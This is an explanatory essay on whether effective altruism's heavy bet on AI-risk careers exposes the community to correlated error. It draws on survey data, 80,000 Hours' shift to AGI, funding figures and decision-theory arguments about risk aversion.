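# Correlated error when a community bets its careers on AI risk

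## What it means for a whole community to be wrong together

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how money and careers can do the most good. An AFP explainer in The Standard traces its roots to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that anyone who thinks it right to ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up comforts to save lives abroad, because distance makes no moral difference. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld quit jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which estimates how much good charities do with the money they get. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, which encouraged people to give at least a tenth of their income to fight global poverty.

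The movement's three big causes are global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk, and its concern with AI grew out of the work on catastrophic risk. It has no leader, and outsiders tend to overstate how much of it is devoted to AI. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, conceded in AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that AI safety gets the most emphasis, but said that global health and development has received much more money for years. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, credits the movement with saving about 340,000 lives through GiveWell, mostly those of young children in poor countries.

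### How AI reached the top of the ranking

Effective altruists usually choose a problem before they choose a job, and they have a standard method for choosing the problem. *Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation* lists three factors: scale (how many people a problem affects, and how badly), solvability, also called tractability (the fraction of the problem that a given increase in resources would solve), and neglectedness (how few resources already go to it). 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on high-impact careers, quantified solvability as the share of a problem that a doubling of resources would solve. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, that share might be 10 to 100% for an easy problem and only 1% for a hard one.

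The method has led people to priorities very different from the ones they started with. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* begins in 2009 with global poverty, where a donation or a year of work seemed to go perhaps 100 times as far as it would on social problems in rich countries. Factory farming came next, since it involved far more suffering and far less money. Then came future generations, whom everyone neglects because they can't vote or buy anything. Including them changes the ranking a lot because it changes how bad extinction looks. A nuclear war that kills everybody is about 1% worse than one that kills 99% of people if only the living count, but it is worse by an enormous factor if all the people who would otherwise have lived later count too. Someone who counts them will want to work on whatever could kill everybody.

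In 2016, 80,000 Hours decided that AI was the most likely candidate. AI risk here means the possibility that advanced AI causes a global catastrophe if people lose control of it, misuse it or seize power with it. Much of the worry concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. The field was also tiny. Even now, 80,000 Hours estimates that around 1,000 people work on aligning and controlling AI. So the problem looked huge, neglected and just about tractable enough to work on.

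Much of this depends on the judgement of scale. In *Seeking explanations of comparative rankings in 80k*, OmariZi asked why factory farming ranked lower than AI. 80,000 Hours replied that it rated the two problems about the same on neglectedness and solvability, but rated AI 100 to 1,000 times higher on scale, so that one estimate accounted for nearly the whole gap. The reply is undated, and the ratings have surely changed since.

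Timelines, or estimates of when AGI or similarly transformative AI will arrive, add urgency. 80,000 Hours moved its proactive effort to AGI in 2025, a move that *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) described as "taking a bet" that might fail. 80,000 Hours now considers AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, but gives neither period a probability above 50%.

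80,000 Hours says its current ranking of problems depends on four assumptions: AGI will probably transform the world and may come soon, existential risks deserve priority because of their scale, future generations matter, and it is fine to work on problems where success is very uncertain. For someone who rejects all four, AI stands out less, while factory farming and global health move up. For someone who rejects only the concern for future generations (and for animals too) but still expects transformative AGI by 2030, AI would plausibly stay at the top, because it threatens people alive today. People might therefore still end up working on AI if they reject the movement's more exotic ethics, but they have much less reason to if they think the claims about AI itself are mistaken.

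The shared premise need not be extreme. Olvera points out that many members, including some who work on AI safety, do not believe that AI will kill everyone. They only need to think the risk is large enough, soon enough and tractable enough to beat the alternatives, and this weaker claim can also be false.

### Independent and correlated failure

When attempts to do good fail, they usually fail for unrelated reasons. A researcher spends three years on a method for detecting deception in AI systems that doesn't work. Someone else drafts a bill that dies in committee. Neither failure makes the other more likely, so a community with hundreds of such projects can expect the successes to make up for the failures.

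Suppose the danger from AI was never serious, or that outside effort could not have reduced it. A detection method could then work perfectly and a bill could pass, but neither would achieve its purpose. This is correlated error, in which a mistake in a shared assumption makes many people's work fail at the same time. Talent and hard work don't protect against it, and neither does having many projects if they all depend on that assumption.

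A standard formula from statistics shows how badly numbers fail to help. Let N people each produce a result with standard deviation s (the usual measure of spread), and let r be the correlation between any two results. If r is 0, one person's outcome gives no information about another's; if r is 1, they succeed and fail together. The variance of the total is N individual variances of s² plus a covariance of rs² for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

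s²[(1 + (N − 1)r)/N]

With N = 1,000 and r = 0, the variance is s²/1,000, so the standard deviation of the average is about 0.03s and the community's result is nearly certain. With r = 0.3, the standard deviation is about 0.55s, and it stays there if the community doubles to 2,000 or recruits a million people. The blog post *variance of N id rv's* shows why by rewriting the variance as rs² + (1 − r)s²/N, where only the second term shrinks as people join. Correlation doesn't change the expected total, only how widely the outcomes spread around it.

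A shared premise can produce a correlation of 0.3 between the outcomes of different projects, even if the people running them work in different buildings and never copy each other. Suppose the premise has an even chance of being true, and each project has an even chance of working if it is true and no chance otherwise. Suppose also that the projects are independent once the truth of the premise is fixed. Any one project then succeeds with probability 1/4. Two given projects both succeed with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8, twice the 1/16 that full independence would give. The correlation is (1/8 − 1/16) divided by (1/4 × 3/4), or 1/3, and all of it comes from the premise.

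The loss can also be expressed as the effective number of independent results, N/(1 + (N − 1)r), which is about 3.3 for 1,000 people and r = 0.3. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, applied this measure to 2.51 million answers that 15 language models gave to rough-estimation questions. On a given question, a model's repeated answers scattered independently around a common error. Averaging thirty answers removed the scatter but not the common error, so the typical team of thirty was only 1.7% more accurate than a single answer. Without the common error, the gain would have been 74 to 79%. Thirty answers were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. The same mechanism applies to people, but the size of the effect doesn't carry over, because copies of a language model are far more alike than members of a social movement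 (the correlation between a model's answers was about 0.9).

There is reason to think that effective altruists' judgements are more correlated than those of a thousand random people. Working out which cause or charity does the most good takes more work than most people can do alone. The encyclopedia entry *Effective Altruism* notes that the movement therefore often centralises it: GiveWell assesses poverty charities, Animal Charity Evaluators assesses animal charities, 80,000 Hours advises on careers, and many members base their donations very closely on the charity recommendations. This division of labour is sensible, but it means that a mistake by one of these organisations affects many people. The forum post *Uncorrelated Bets* calls such correlation "insidious", since two donors who support quite different charities may rely on the same evaluator and share its blind spot.

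Agreement among the members is weaker evidence that they are right than the headcount suggests. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), majority votes beat individuals when each voter does better than chance and the voters' errors are not highly correlated, but social influence can amplify the errors they share. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) reports that people who see one another's predictions make more similar ones, and that the group can become less accurate.

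None of this implies that the shared belief is false. People also converge on true beliefs, and a community that unanimously ignored a real danger from AI would also have been wrong together. But people outside statistics share the worry. *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an Economist editorial carried by the Hindustan Times, observes that effective altruists fear machines that optimise for a single, fatally wrong objective, and that a small group of people can make the same mistake.

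### A community of 1,000 people

An example with round numbers makes the choice easier to see. The numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured them.

A community has 1,000 people. Each can work on AI risk or on something else. Work on AI yields 10 units of good per person if the shared premise is true, which has a probability of 0.5, and 0 if it is false. Other work yields 3 units per person for certain. (The 10 can be an average over projects that work and projects that don't. With hundreds of people in the field, that kind of luck evens out.)

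| Where the 1,000 people work | Premise true | Premise false | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on AI | 10,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| 600 on AI, 400 on other work | 7,200 | 1,200 | 4,200 |
| All on other work | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

The last column gives expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Putting everyone on AI has the highest expected value, but it also carries an even chance that 1,000 careers produce nothing. The 600/400 split always yields at least 1,200 units, though its expected value is 800 units, or 16%, lower than that of putting everyone on AI.

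If the 1,000 AI careers instead depended on 1,000 separate premises, each with its own even chance of being true, the expected total would still be 5,000, but the standard deviation would be only about 158, and the community would almost never end up below 4,500. Hardly anyone would bother to hedge, because the problem comes from sharing a premise.

Whether to give up 800 expected units for a minimum of 1,200 depends partly on one's attitude to risk. A risk-neutral person ranks options by expected value alone and puts everyone on AI. A risk-averse person will give up some expected value to make bad outcomes less likely. Effective Altruism Concepts, a reference site, distinguishes this from the risk aversion familiar in economics. An ordinary investor avoids gambles because a second million dollars improves their life less than the first did. That reason applies much less to altruists, since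 the thousandth child saved matters as much as the first, and the returns to altruistic effort diminish far more slowly than the personal benefits of money. The table's units already measure good, so someone who prefers the split must either care about the spread of outcomes itself or think the table leaves something out.

Three positions on what the community should do run through the debate:

- Each person should take the option with the highest expected value, even if that puts the whole community on the same bet.
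- The community should treat its people as a portfolio and spread them across causes, because each additional person in a crowded field achieves less than the one before, and this holds even for someone who is risk-neutral.
- The community should knowingly accept less expected good in return for more certainty of doing some.

Part of the disagreement is philosophical. Effective Altruism Concepts reports that pure risk aversion looks irrational under various assumptions, but that the philosopher Lara Buchak defends it as rational. No discovery about AI will settle that dispute. Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts.

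Whether someone should work on AI depends partly on the probability that the premise is true. With payoffs of 10 and 3, AI work has the higher expected value only if that probability is above 0.3, so someone at 0.5 and someone at 0.2 will disagree about careers even if they have the same attitude to risk. The choice also depends on how quickly returns diminish. In the table, the thousandth person on AI adds as much as the first, which is almost certainly wrong, and 80,000 Hours gives diminishing returns as a reason for people to spread out. At even odds, an additional person would do more expected good elsewhere once their work on AI would add fewer than 6 units if the premise is true. The portfolio view holds only if returns fall to that point before everyone in the community is working on AI.

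It also matters whether a failure does harm beyond the units lost. In the replies to *Uncorrelated Bets*, one reader argues that most good deeds benefit people directly and don't return resources to the movement, so correlated bets are no problem in themselves and the community should choose whichever has the highest expected value. Another replies that people and reputation do compound, because good people attract more good people and a disgrace drives them away, much as the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX badly damaged the movement. If the second reader is right, the zero in the table understates the loss, because a failure would also leave the community with fewer resources for later work.

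It could also be too harsh to assume that AI specialists would produce zero if the premise failed. If they could change fields and still produce 2 units each, the all-AI community would produce 2,000 units in the bad case and the split community 2,400. Hedging's advantage in that case would shrink from 1,200 units to 400.

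## How much of the community has moved to AI risk

Most effective altruists have probably not moved to AI risk, and on average they don't want most of the movement's resources to go there. The most committed members lean further towards it. Career advice is the most focused on it, because 80,000 Hours has almost stopped researching anything else. Nobody seems to have published the share of members' full-time work that depends on AI, which would settle the question.

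### What members say they prioritise

The best data come from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that surveys people who identify with the movement. Of the roughly 1,850 people who rated causes in the latest edition, 35% called AI risk a top priority, compared with 30% for global health and poverty, 21% for animal welfare and 15% for biosecurity (Pedersen and Moss, 2025, *EA Survey 2024*). About 70% rated AI risk a top or "near-top" priority, and about the same share did so for global health.

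Respondents rated each cause separately and could give several the highest mark, so the 35% is not the share of members who ranked AI above every other cause. The top-priority shares for those four causes and mental health (5%) already add up to 106%.

Another question measures concentration better, because respondents had to divide the movement's resources between broad groups of causes. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* gives the average answers: 36.6% for helping people in the near term, 35.0% for longtermist causes, 24.3% for helping animals in the near term and 10.0% for anything else. (These add up to 105.9%.) Longtermist causes are those that people choose mainly for their effect on the long-run future. The survey put all global catastrophic risks in that group, so the 35.0% covers work on pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI.

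One reader asked whether people who expect AGI within ten years might have counted AI as a near-term cause rather than a longtermist one. The survey team replied that people who rated AI highly gave almost twice as much to the longtermist group and less to the near-term groups. So there can't be a large AI majority that the 35% figure misses.

Members who called themselves highly or considerably engaged would put 38.9% of the movement's resources into longtermist causes, compared with 29.7% for less engaged members. The gap is wider for near-term work on people, which got 29.6% from the more engaged and 45.8% from the rest. Pedersen and Moss found that engagement predicted people's priorities better than age, gender or any other characteristic they tested. But even the more engaged group's 38.9% covers other longtermist causes as well as AI. The earlier example of a community with 600 of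 its 1,000 people working on AI looked like the cautious option, but it would be far too concentrated for the average committed member.

Respondents tend to start out favouring near-term causes and become more longtermist over time. The two groups could differ because people meet good arguments, because they absorb the views of those around them, or because those who aren't persuaded lose interest. If people are mostly absorbing the views of those around them, their agreement is weaker evidence for longtermism.

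The direction of change is fairly clear. Global health led easily in 2015. Ratings for AI and animal welfare have risen steadily since the survey first included them, and they are the only causes whose ratings have risen since 2022. The size of the recent rise is less certain, because the number of people rating causes has fallen by almost 40% from roughly 3,000 in the 2022 *EA Survey*, and some of the change may come from who stopped answering. Nobody has a list of the movement's members to check either sample against.

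Respondents were also asked whether they endorsed being roughly risk-neutral, even if that made it likelier that they would have no impact at all. The average answer was neutral, and most respondents were near the middle. Those who agreed tended to rate AI higher and global health lower. The people most in favor of betting on AI are therefore disproportionately people who say they accept the risk of having no impact, which makes the bet somewhat easier to defend as a choice for themselves. This doesn't show that the rest of the community has accepted the bet.

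### Opinions are not jobs

People can call AI a top priority without working on it. Only 28.7% of respondents in 2024 gave full-time work on an impactful cause as their main way of doing good. Another 26.5% named giving money, and 26% were building skills for later. The full-time share was 42.4% among highly engaged respondents and 11.7% among the less engaged. Most members are therefore not yet staking a career on any cause, although many of those building skills may be preparing for jobs in AI.

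There are no figures for what the full-time workers work on. There is little evidence even on staff of EA organisations, who are a natural group to examine because they set priorities for others. In 2024 Rethink Priorities surveyed people who attended the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for those who run the movement's core organisations, and got 25 responses. A shorter version for other organisations got seven, too few to support any percentage.

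The larger survey could probably provide better evidence, because its data identify people who work at EA organisations. In a forum comment, Moss used it to compare these staff with other respondents, and found that 36.9% of the staff were women or non-binary, against 29.1% of the others. The same comparison by cause should be possible.

The answer also depends on who is sampled. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* uses a survey that recruited only people who spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause, and left out anyone who was still deciding or who worked in an ordinary job in order to donate. This sample is closer to the group whose careers are at stake, but it doesn't represent the community's whole membership.

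Surveys of effective altruists may also miss some of the people who matter here. According to *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, AI safety groups are often displacing EA groups on university campuses, and some people deep in AI safety regard effective altruism as a legacy movement that will fade. A student who enters the field through an AI safety group may never call herself an effective altruist or see the survey, but her career would still depend on the shared premise. Pay also draws people into AI safety. The essay puts starting pay for technical safety research at some employers at around $1 million a year, including equity.

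Conference programmes might offer another measure, but there doesn't seem to be a published count of recent EA conference sessions by cause.

### The 80,000 Hours decision

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, but it kept researching other problems until it announced its move to AGI in March 2025. In the original forum announcement, it called AGI by 2030 plausible, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It believed it could bring in more people while there was still a chance to influence the laws and norms for AGI, which were not yet in place.

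It would do "little to no investigation" into careers unrelated to AI, and would do less to build the EA community in general. Old articles would stay online, perhaps less prominently. The job board would still list non-AI jobs but set a higher bar for them. Staff would judge new work by how much it helped AI go better, which could include work not primarily about AI, such as biosecurity where AI makes engineered pandemics more likely.

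How much this changed depended on the programme. Advisers had already been prioritising people interested in AI, while the podcast had covered many subjects. Listing a job in global health takes little away from finding jobs in AI, but writing an article about global health takes time that a writer could have spent on AGI. So the largest cut was to new research on other subjects, which a reader would need to find out that another career had become a better option.

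80,000 Hours defended its bet as the right thing to do in expectation. It said that most of the very best ways to have an impact now involved AGI, but it didn't think everyone trying to maximise their impact should work on AI, and it told readers to consider their own situation and fit. It also accepted that other causes would become more neglected. The advice is sensible for people who aren't suited to AI work, but 80,000 Hours itself no longer pays much attention to the other causes they might work on.

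Until January 2026, the version on 80,000 Hours' website referred to "AGI by 2030". The organisation then changed this to "within the next decade", to match its view that AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035, but kept the same strategy.

The original case for the strategy relied heavily on urgency, and part of that urgency went away within a year. The strategy may not have needed to change, because a few more years would also give recruits time to become useful. 80,000 Hours had said it would need a fairly strong reason to change course, and that it planned to identify signs that the strategy was failing.

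The sharpest criticism under the announcement came from a commenter called Rocky, who thought the new direction was valuable but that giving up the old one was a mistake. Rocky argued that a trusted career adviser covering many causes, refined over thirteen years, would be hard to replace, and that smaller projects couldn't fill the gap soon. Rocky also argued that if transformative AI was five years away, the world would need its nuclear and biosecurity experts at their best, whether or not they believed in short timelines. Rocky wanted the AGI work launched under a separate name.

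A staff member replied that 80,000 Hours had considered a separate website and might still build one, but would still have to decide what to do with its existing staff and site. The existing site didn't convey the urgency they felt. The staff member agreed that the risks to the wider community were real but thought them less stark than Rocky did, because the career guide would stay up and AI had already been the top-ranked problem for years.

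Other career advisers exist. 80,000 Hours has pointed readers to Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds Probably Good, High Impact Medicine and High Impact Professionals, and has nearly tripled the funding available to its programme for effective giving and careers in 2026. These groups offer some protection against a mistake by 80,000 Hours, but how much depends on how many people they reach and whether students who have never heard of them find them before choosing a job.

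### Where the money goes

The grants look much less concentrated on AI than the career advice does. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) put its total for 2025 at over $1 billion, an increase of more than 50%. In December 2025, Coefficient Giving committed $175 million for 2026 to the global health recommendations of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and it has since raised that commitment to $1 billion. In *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell reported $418 million in grants for 2025 and expected to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026.

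A rough upper limit on AI's share of Coefficient Giving's 2026 funding is half. If its funding outside GiveWell came to $1 billion, about as much as its entire 2025 total, and all of that went to AI, the other half of its money would still go to global health through GiveWell. Assuming the same $1 billion, AI's actual share must be well below half, since the organisation has many other programmes. The encyclopedia entry *Coefficient Giving* lists 13 funds, including one that will spend $120 million over three years on economic growth and scientific progress.

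But 2026 is an unusual year to judge by, as Coefficient Giving calls the GiveWell increase a one-off surge. Neither the annual total nor a single large commitment shows how the division between causes has changed over time, which would take a yearly breakdown by cause using the same categories throughout.

*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about 86% of its 2025 money to AI and 7% to biosecurity. The figures are inexact because they come from sorting 89 organisations into one or two causes each after a brief look at their websites, but no plausible re-sorting would make the funding balanced across causes.

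Grant totals are also a poor guide to how many people work on each cause. Global health can absorb a billion dollars in nets, medicines and vaccines without many effective altruists changing jobs, while AI research and policy spend much of their money on salaries. A movement could therefore give most of its money to global health while most of its full-time workers are in AI.

Cause labels can also obscure how much someone's work depends on predictions about AI. In 2026 Coefficient Giving invited proposals on global health and wellbeing in an era of transformative AI, with $10–30 million to spend. According to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), the money is for research, policy and field-building to help AI advances improve health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries, and not for building AI health tools. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* recommends this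 way of thinking. It treats AI as a set of predictions that bear on most causes, and urges people in global development to take the coming transformation seriously. That may well be good advice, but it means a survey could count a researcher who prepares a poor country's health system for transformative AI as a global health worker, even though much of her work would lose its point if the transformation didn't come.

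## The case for each person choosing the highest expected value

The simplest response to correlated error is to ignore it. Each person estimates the expected good of each available career and chooses the one with the most, however many of their friends are doing the same. A community that follows this rule may end up almost entirely in AI safety, and on this view that is a problem only if the estimates are wrong. The rule sounds reckless mainly because people are used to decisions about their own lives, where caution is usually wise.

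### Why altruists have less reason for caution

In his January 2012 post *Salary or startup?*, Carl Shulman, then director of careers research at 80,000 Hours, showed how much risk aversion lowers the value of a startup to its founders. He used data that the economists Robert Hall and Susan Woodward had collected on thousands of American startups with venture capital. The founders' stake was worth $9.2 million on average, but in two-thirds of the companies it was worth less than $1 million, and the top tenth of companies produced over 90% of the founders' wealth. Hall and Woodward also calculated the guaranteed sum that would be worth as much as this gamble to founders who spent the money on themselves. With a fairly standard degree of risk aversion, it was about $0.9 million, 90% below the average, because a tenth million buys much less happiness than the first.

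Risk reduces a startup's value much less for founders who plan to give the money away. Shulman treated a certain donation of $1,000 as about as good as a one in ten chance of donating $10,000, so an altruist can value the startup at closer to $9.2 million. The data make startups look better than they are, since many never raise venture capital. Shulman also noted that the donations must stay small relative to the cause, or the best uses for them will run out.

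Tomasik (2013), in *When should altruists be financially risk-averse?*, started from the same idea, that sparing ten animals from suffering is ten times as good as sparing one, even if the donor doesn't feel ten times better about it. Risky jobs may pay more on average because most people want compensation for the risk, and an altruist who doesn't mind the risk can donate the extra pay. Tomasik thought this held for investments too, but noted that riskier stocks may not earn more in practice. He also concluded that donors to large charities should usually pick just one, since splitting a donation moves money from the best charity to the second best. He thought altruistic returns diminish somewhat, and guessed that $1 billion would be worth at most 300 to 500 times as much to him as $1 million, but they diminish far more slowly than the returns to personal spending.

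80,000 Hours' *Be more ambitious* adds that long shots are neglected. If an official funds five projects that each have a 10% chance of success, she will probably lose her job because all five failed, even if each was an excellent bet. People who can tolerate failure therefore face less competition. The post also tells readers that, before aiming high, they should rule out paths that could do serious harm or stop them from trying again.

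The same reasoning applies to AI. *Donating to high risk high reward charities* criticises effective altruists for favouring the Against Malaria Foundation, which it credits with saving a life for around $3,000, over the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was trying to keep human-level AI from causing extinction. At that price, $3 million saves 1,000 lives. The same money spent on AI risk would save as many lives in expectation if it cut the chance of 8 billion deaths by one in 8 million. A risk-neutral donor who thinks it would cut the chance by more than that should spend it on AI risk, although her $3 million will almost certainly make no difference.

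Even people who accept this reasoning find it hard to follow. In *Diversify Your Moral Risk Portfolio*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog holds that a one in ten chance of saving ten people is exactly as good as saving one person for certain. But he admits that he can't get himself to act on this, and he recommends spreading donations as a concession to human weakness. A career is harder to spread, because few people could become good at ten different jobs. But an estimate of a career's expected value should also account for the person's motivation. If she would quit AI safety after two years because she feared she was wasting her life, a career in it has a lower expected value for her than for someone who would stay.

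### What correlation does to a risk-neutral choice

Suppose two rescue teams each have an even chance of saving a separate group of 100 people. If their luck is independent, they save nobody a quarter of the time, 100 people half of the time and 200 people a quarter of the time. If both rely on the same weather forecast, they save either nobody or 200 people, with even chances. In both cases, the average is 100 and each person has an even chance of rescue, so it is hard to see why any of them should mind that either both groups will be saved or neither will.

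The same reasoning applies to the imaginary community of 1,000. Moving 400 people out of AI gains 1,200 units of good if the premise is false and loses 2,800 if it is true. At even odds, that is an expected loss of 800 units. Real people would be affected in either case.

This argument assumes that the good done by separate projects adds up. If a second success is worth less than the first, even a risk-neutral person will prefer projects that don't all succeed or fail together. The case for a portfolio starts from this preference.

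*Uncorrelated Bets* argues for diversification with two imaginary investments. Each year, money in Tesla has a 95% chance of growing tenfold and a 5% chance of vanishing, while money in Google has an even chance of doubling or staying the same. The expected return is 9.5 times the stake for Tesla and 1.5 times for Google. But an investor who puts everything into Tesla every year has less than a 1% chance of having any money left after 100 years, because a single bad year wipes out both her money and everything she could have earned from it later.

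One commenter replied, though, that most altruistic results aren't reinvested. Suppose that a donor gets a fresh $100 every year, invests it for a year and gives away whatever it becomes. Over 100 years she can expect to give about $95,000 if she invests in Tesla and $15,000 if she invests in Google. If Tesla goes to zero one year, she loses only that year's gift. Similarly, a failed bet on AI would waste one generation's careers, but the next generation would still have its own. The commenter made an exception for bets meant to increase the movement's own resources, since those can compound.

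### The rest of the world as a hedge

Effective altruists are also a tiny fraction of the people trying to do good. If the worries about AI turn out to be baseless, hospitals will still treat patients, aid agencies will still deliver food and governments will still vaccinate children. The world already spreads its effort over many causes, and a thousand people who move into AI barely change that.

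Christiano (2013), in *Risk aversion and investment for altruists*, began with a similar argument about money: one donor's fortune is so small compared with all philanthropy that doubling it roughly doubles the good it can do. But he noted that investors tend to gain and lose together, so a donor who loses money in a crash loses it just when charities are getting less from everyone else. The argument therefore holds only if others aren't making the same bet. On AI they mostly aren't, which supports the risk-neutral view.

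Christiano thought that if only a few people support a cause and they all follow the same strategy, they do want to diversify as a group. This exception is more awkward for effective altruists, because they deliberately look for neglected causes. If the effective altruists who work on factory farming all left for AI, the world's hospitals and aid agencies wouldn't replace them. The rest of the world already spends a great deal on global health, so it is a good hedge there, but it is a poor hedge for causes that depend heavily on the movement.

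The size of the group also matters to advisers. Benjamin Hilton told the Clearer Thinking podcast that if only ten people really wanted to do the most good, he might send them all to work on existential risk. But he didn't think that nearly everyone with this aim should work on it.

### The long-run argument

None of this will persuade someone who simply dislikes risk. Another argument, meant for her, is that the risk disappears if people make enough bets.

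Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, imagines a disease that has infected 1,000 people in a city. One response has a 50% chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. The other saves 400 people for certain, and many people would choose it. But if 100 cities face this choice and their results are independent, the risky policy saves about 50,000 people and the safe one saves 40,000. The chance that the risky policy does not save more people than the safe one is 2.8%, and it falls towards zero as the number of cities grows. This follows from the law of large numbers, by which the average of many independent results almost surely approaches the expected value.

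Zhao concedes that this simple version isn't enough. A person may face a given decision only once, and it may not help to tell a risk-averse person that a bad result is very unlikely, because giving bad results extra weight is what makes her risk-averse. In his own version, each decision is part of a long series of different decisions, made over a lifetime or by many people. He claims that all but the most risk-averse would want the whole series to maximise expected value. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, similarly argued that Buchak's theory of rational risk aversion ends up recommending nearly the same choices as orthodox expected utility theory.

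Hayden Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, found many exceptions. One of his examples compares curing one person of blindness for certain with a 1% chance of curing 101 people. Someone who values results by the square root of the number cured would need more than 2,540 independent repetitions before she preferred the gamble. The number depends on the gamble, but a community of 1,000 careers isn't automatically a long enough run. Under risk-averse theories, the safe option can also remain preferable when the stakes are very high, and Wilkinson mentions choosing a career path as a high-stakes decision that people may never repeat.

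A shared premise weakens the argument more than any of these exceptions. Suppose the 100 cities all use the same untested drug, which works either everywhere or nowhere. The expected number of lives saved is still 50,000, but the risky policy now has an even chance of saving nobody, and adding more cities doesn't lower that chance.

The same thing can happen to careers. *Be more ambitious* points out that if thousands of readers take on projects with a 10% chance of success, there will be hundreds of successes. That is right if the projects are independent. Out of 3,000, about 300 would succeed, and fewer than 250 successes would be very unlikely. But a project could have a 10% chance because its premise has a 50% chance of being true and the project has a 20% chance of working if it is. If all 3,000 projects share that premise, either about 600 succeed or none do. Having many projects averages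 out the luck of each one but doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the premise they share.

A risk-averse person can use the long-run argument to accept most of the risks of her particular AI safety project, but not the risk that the whole field is a mistake. A risk-neutral person doesn't need the argument to accept either kind of risk.

### Wilkinson's argument from distant choosers

In *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, Wilkinson (2022) counts people elsewhere in the universe to try to extend the long-run argument for maximizing expected value to a decision that one person makes only once.

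The argument starts from evidential decision theory, which ranks options by what a person should expect to happen given that she chooses them, counting the choice itself as evidence. The standard illustration is Newcomb's problem. A player can take a closed box, or take both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if she expected the player to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the player to take both. Evidential decision theorists take only the closed box, because people who do so nearly always find the million. Causal decision theorists take both, because the choice can't change what is already in the closed box.

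Suppose someone must choose between a safe way of doing good and a risky way with a higher expected value. The universe probably contains a vast number of other decision-makers who think much as she does and face choices with similar stakes. If she takes the risky option, she gets evidence that many of them do too. If she also thinks that good done far away counts as much as good done nearby, she must compare many repetitions of the safe option with many of the risky one. By the law of large numbers, the risky option almost certainly produces the larger total, and even most risk-averse people prefer an almost certain larger total.

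Wilkinson grants that "almost certainly" leaves some room for caution, since with a finite number of choosers, a sufficiently risk-averse person can still prefer the safe option. But several leading cosmological theories imply an infinite universe with infinitely many people nearly identical to any of us. Both totals are then infinite, so he compares them by adding up the good within some region and letting the region grow. With probability 1, the risky option is ahead in every region beyond a certain size, and under any plausible theory of risk, it is unreasonable to prefer an option that is sure to do worse. He thinks that even a 0.001 probability of infinitely many such choosers is enough, unless someone's attitude to risk is extreme. The argument still holds if some distant people tend to choose the opposite of what the person here chooses, as long as they are a minority.

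Wilkinson allows that a reader who finds risk neutrality absurd can instead take the argument as a reason to reject evidential decision theory. A causal decision theorist can ignore the argument, since a person's choice of job has no effect on distant galaxies.

The basic argument requires that people's choices are correlated but their results are not. Wilkinson also considers the case where the results are correlated. Suppose that one option saves one life for certain and another has an even chance of saving three. If the gamble works here, that may be evidence that it works elsewhere, in which case the ordinary law of large numbers no longer applies. Bernstein's 1927 version of the law still applies if the variance of each result is bounded and the correlation between results falls towards zero as the choosers get further apart. Wilkinson finds both conditions plausible, because what happens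 here should be weaker and weaker evidence about what happens elsewhere as the distance grows.

Among effective altruists on Earth, the correlation doesn't weaken. If every project depends on one premise, the first person's result is as closely correlated with the thousandth person's as with the second's.

Whether the argument works across the whole universe depends on why the premise might be false. Some possible errors are local. If AGI takes much longer than people expect because chips became scarce on Earth or governments intervened, that is very little evidence about other planets. Such errors average out across many worlds, so an evidentialist can still expect the total to come out ahead, though people on Earth may get nothing from it.

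Other errors would be the same everywhere. If advanced AI is by nature easy to control, or impossible to control, that would be true for every civilisation that builds it, and distance wouldn't weaken the correlation. The case for an AI safety career includes claims like these as well as claims that could be true in one place and false in another, so Wilkinson's argument doesn't address the concern of a risk-averse person whose main doubt is about the nature of AI.

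Bounded variance is also doubtful for anyone who works on AI for the sake of the long-run future. Wilkinson claims it only for decisions with limited stakes. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future* he argues that humanity's future may have no defined expected value, as with a Cauchy distribution, whose extremes are so likely that the average of a million draws is as unpredictable as a single draw. If he is right, expected value alone can't rank any real option above another, which would be a problem for the whole approach, not only this argument. The problem is smaller for people who work on AI to protect those alive today, because the number of lives at stake is limited.

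### When everyone's calculation contains the same mistake

All of these arguments assume that people can estimate expected values reasonably well. A commenter under *Diversify Your Moral Risk Portfolio* doubts that they can, and considers this doubt the most rational argument for a portfolio. Estimates contain errors, so the option with the highest estimate is likely to be overestimated. Suppose that ten causes are each worth 5 units, and that the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 8 on average, so someone who picks that cause will usually be disappointed, even if she did the calculation honestly.

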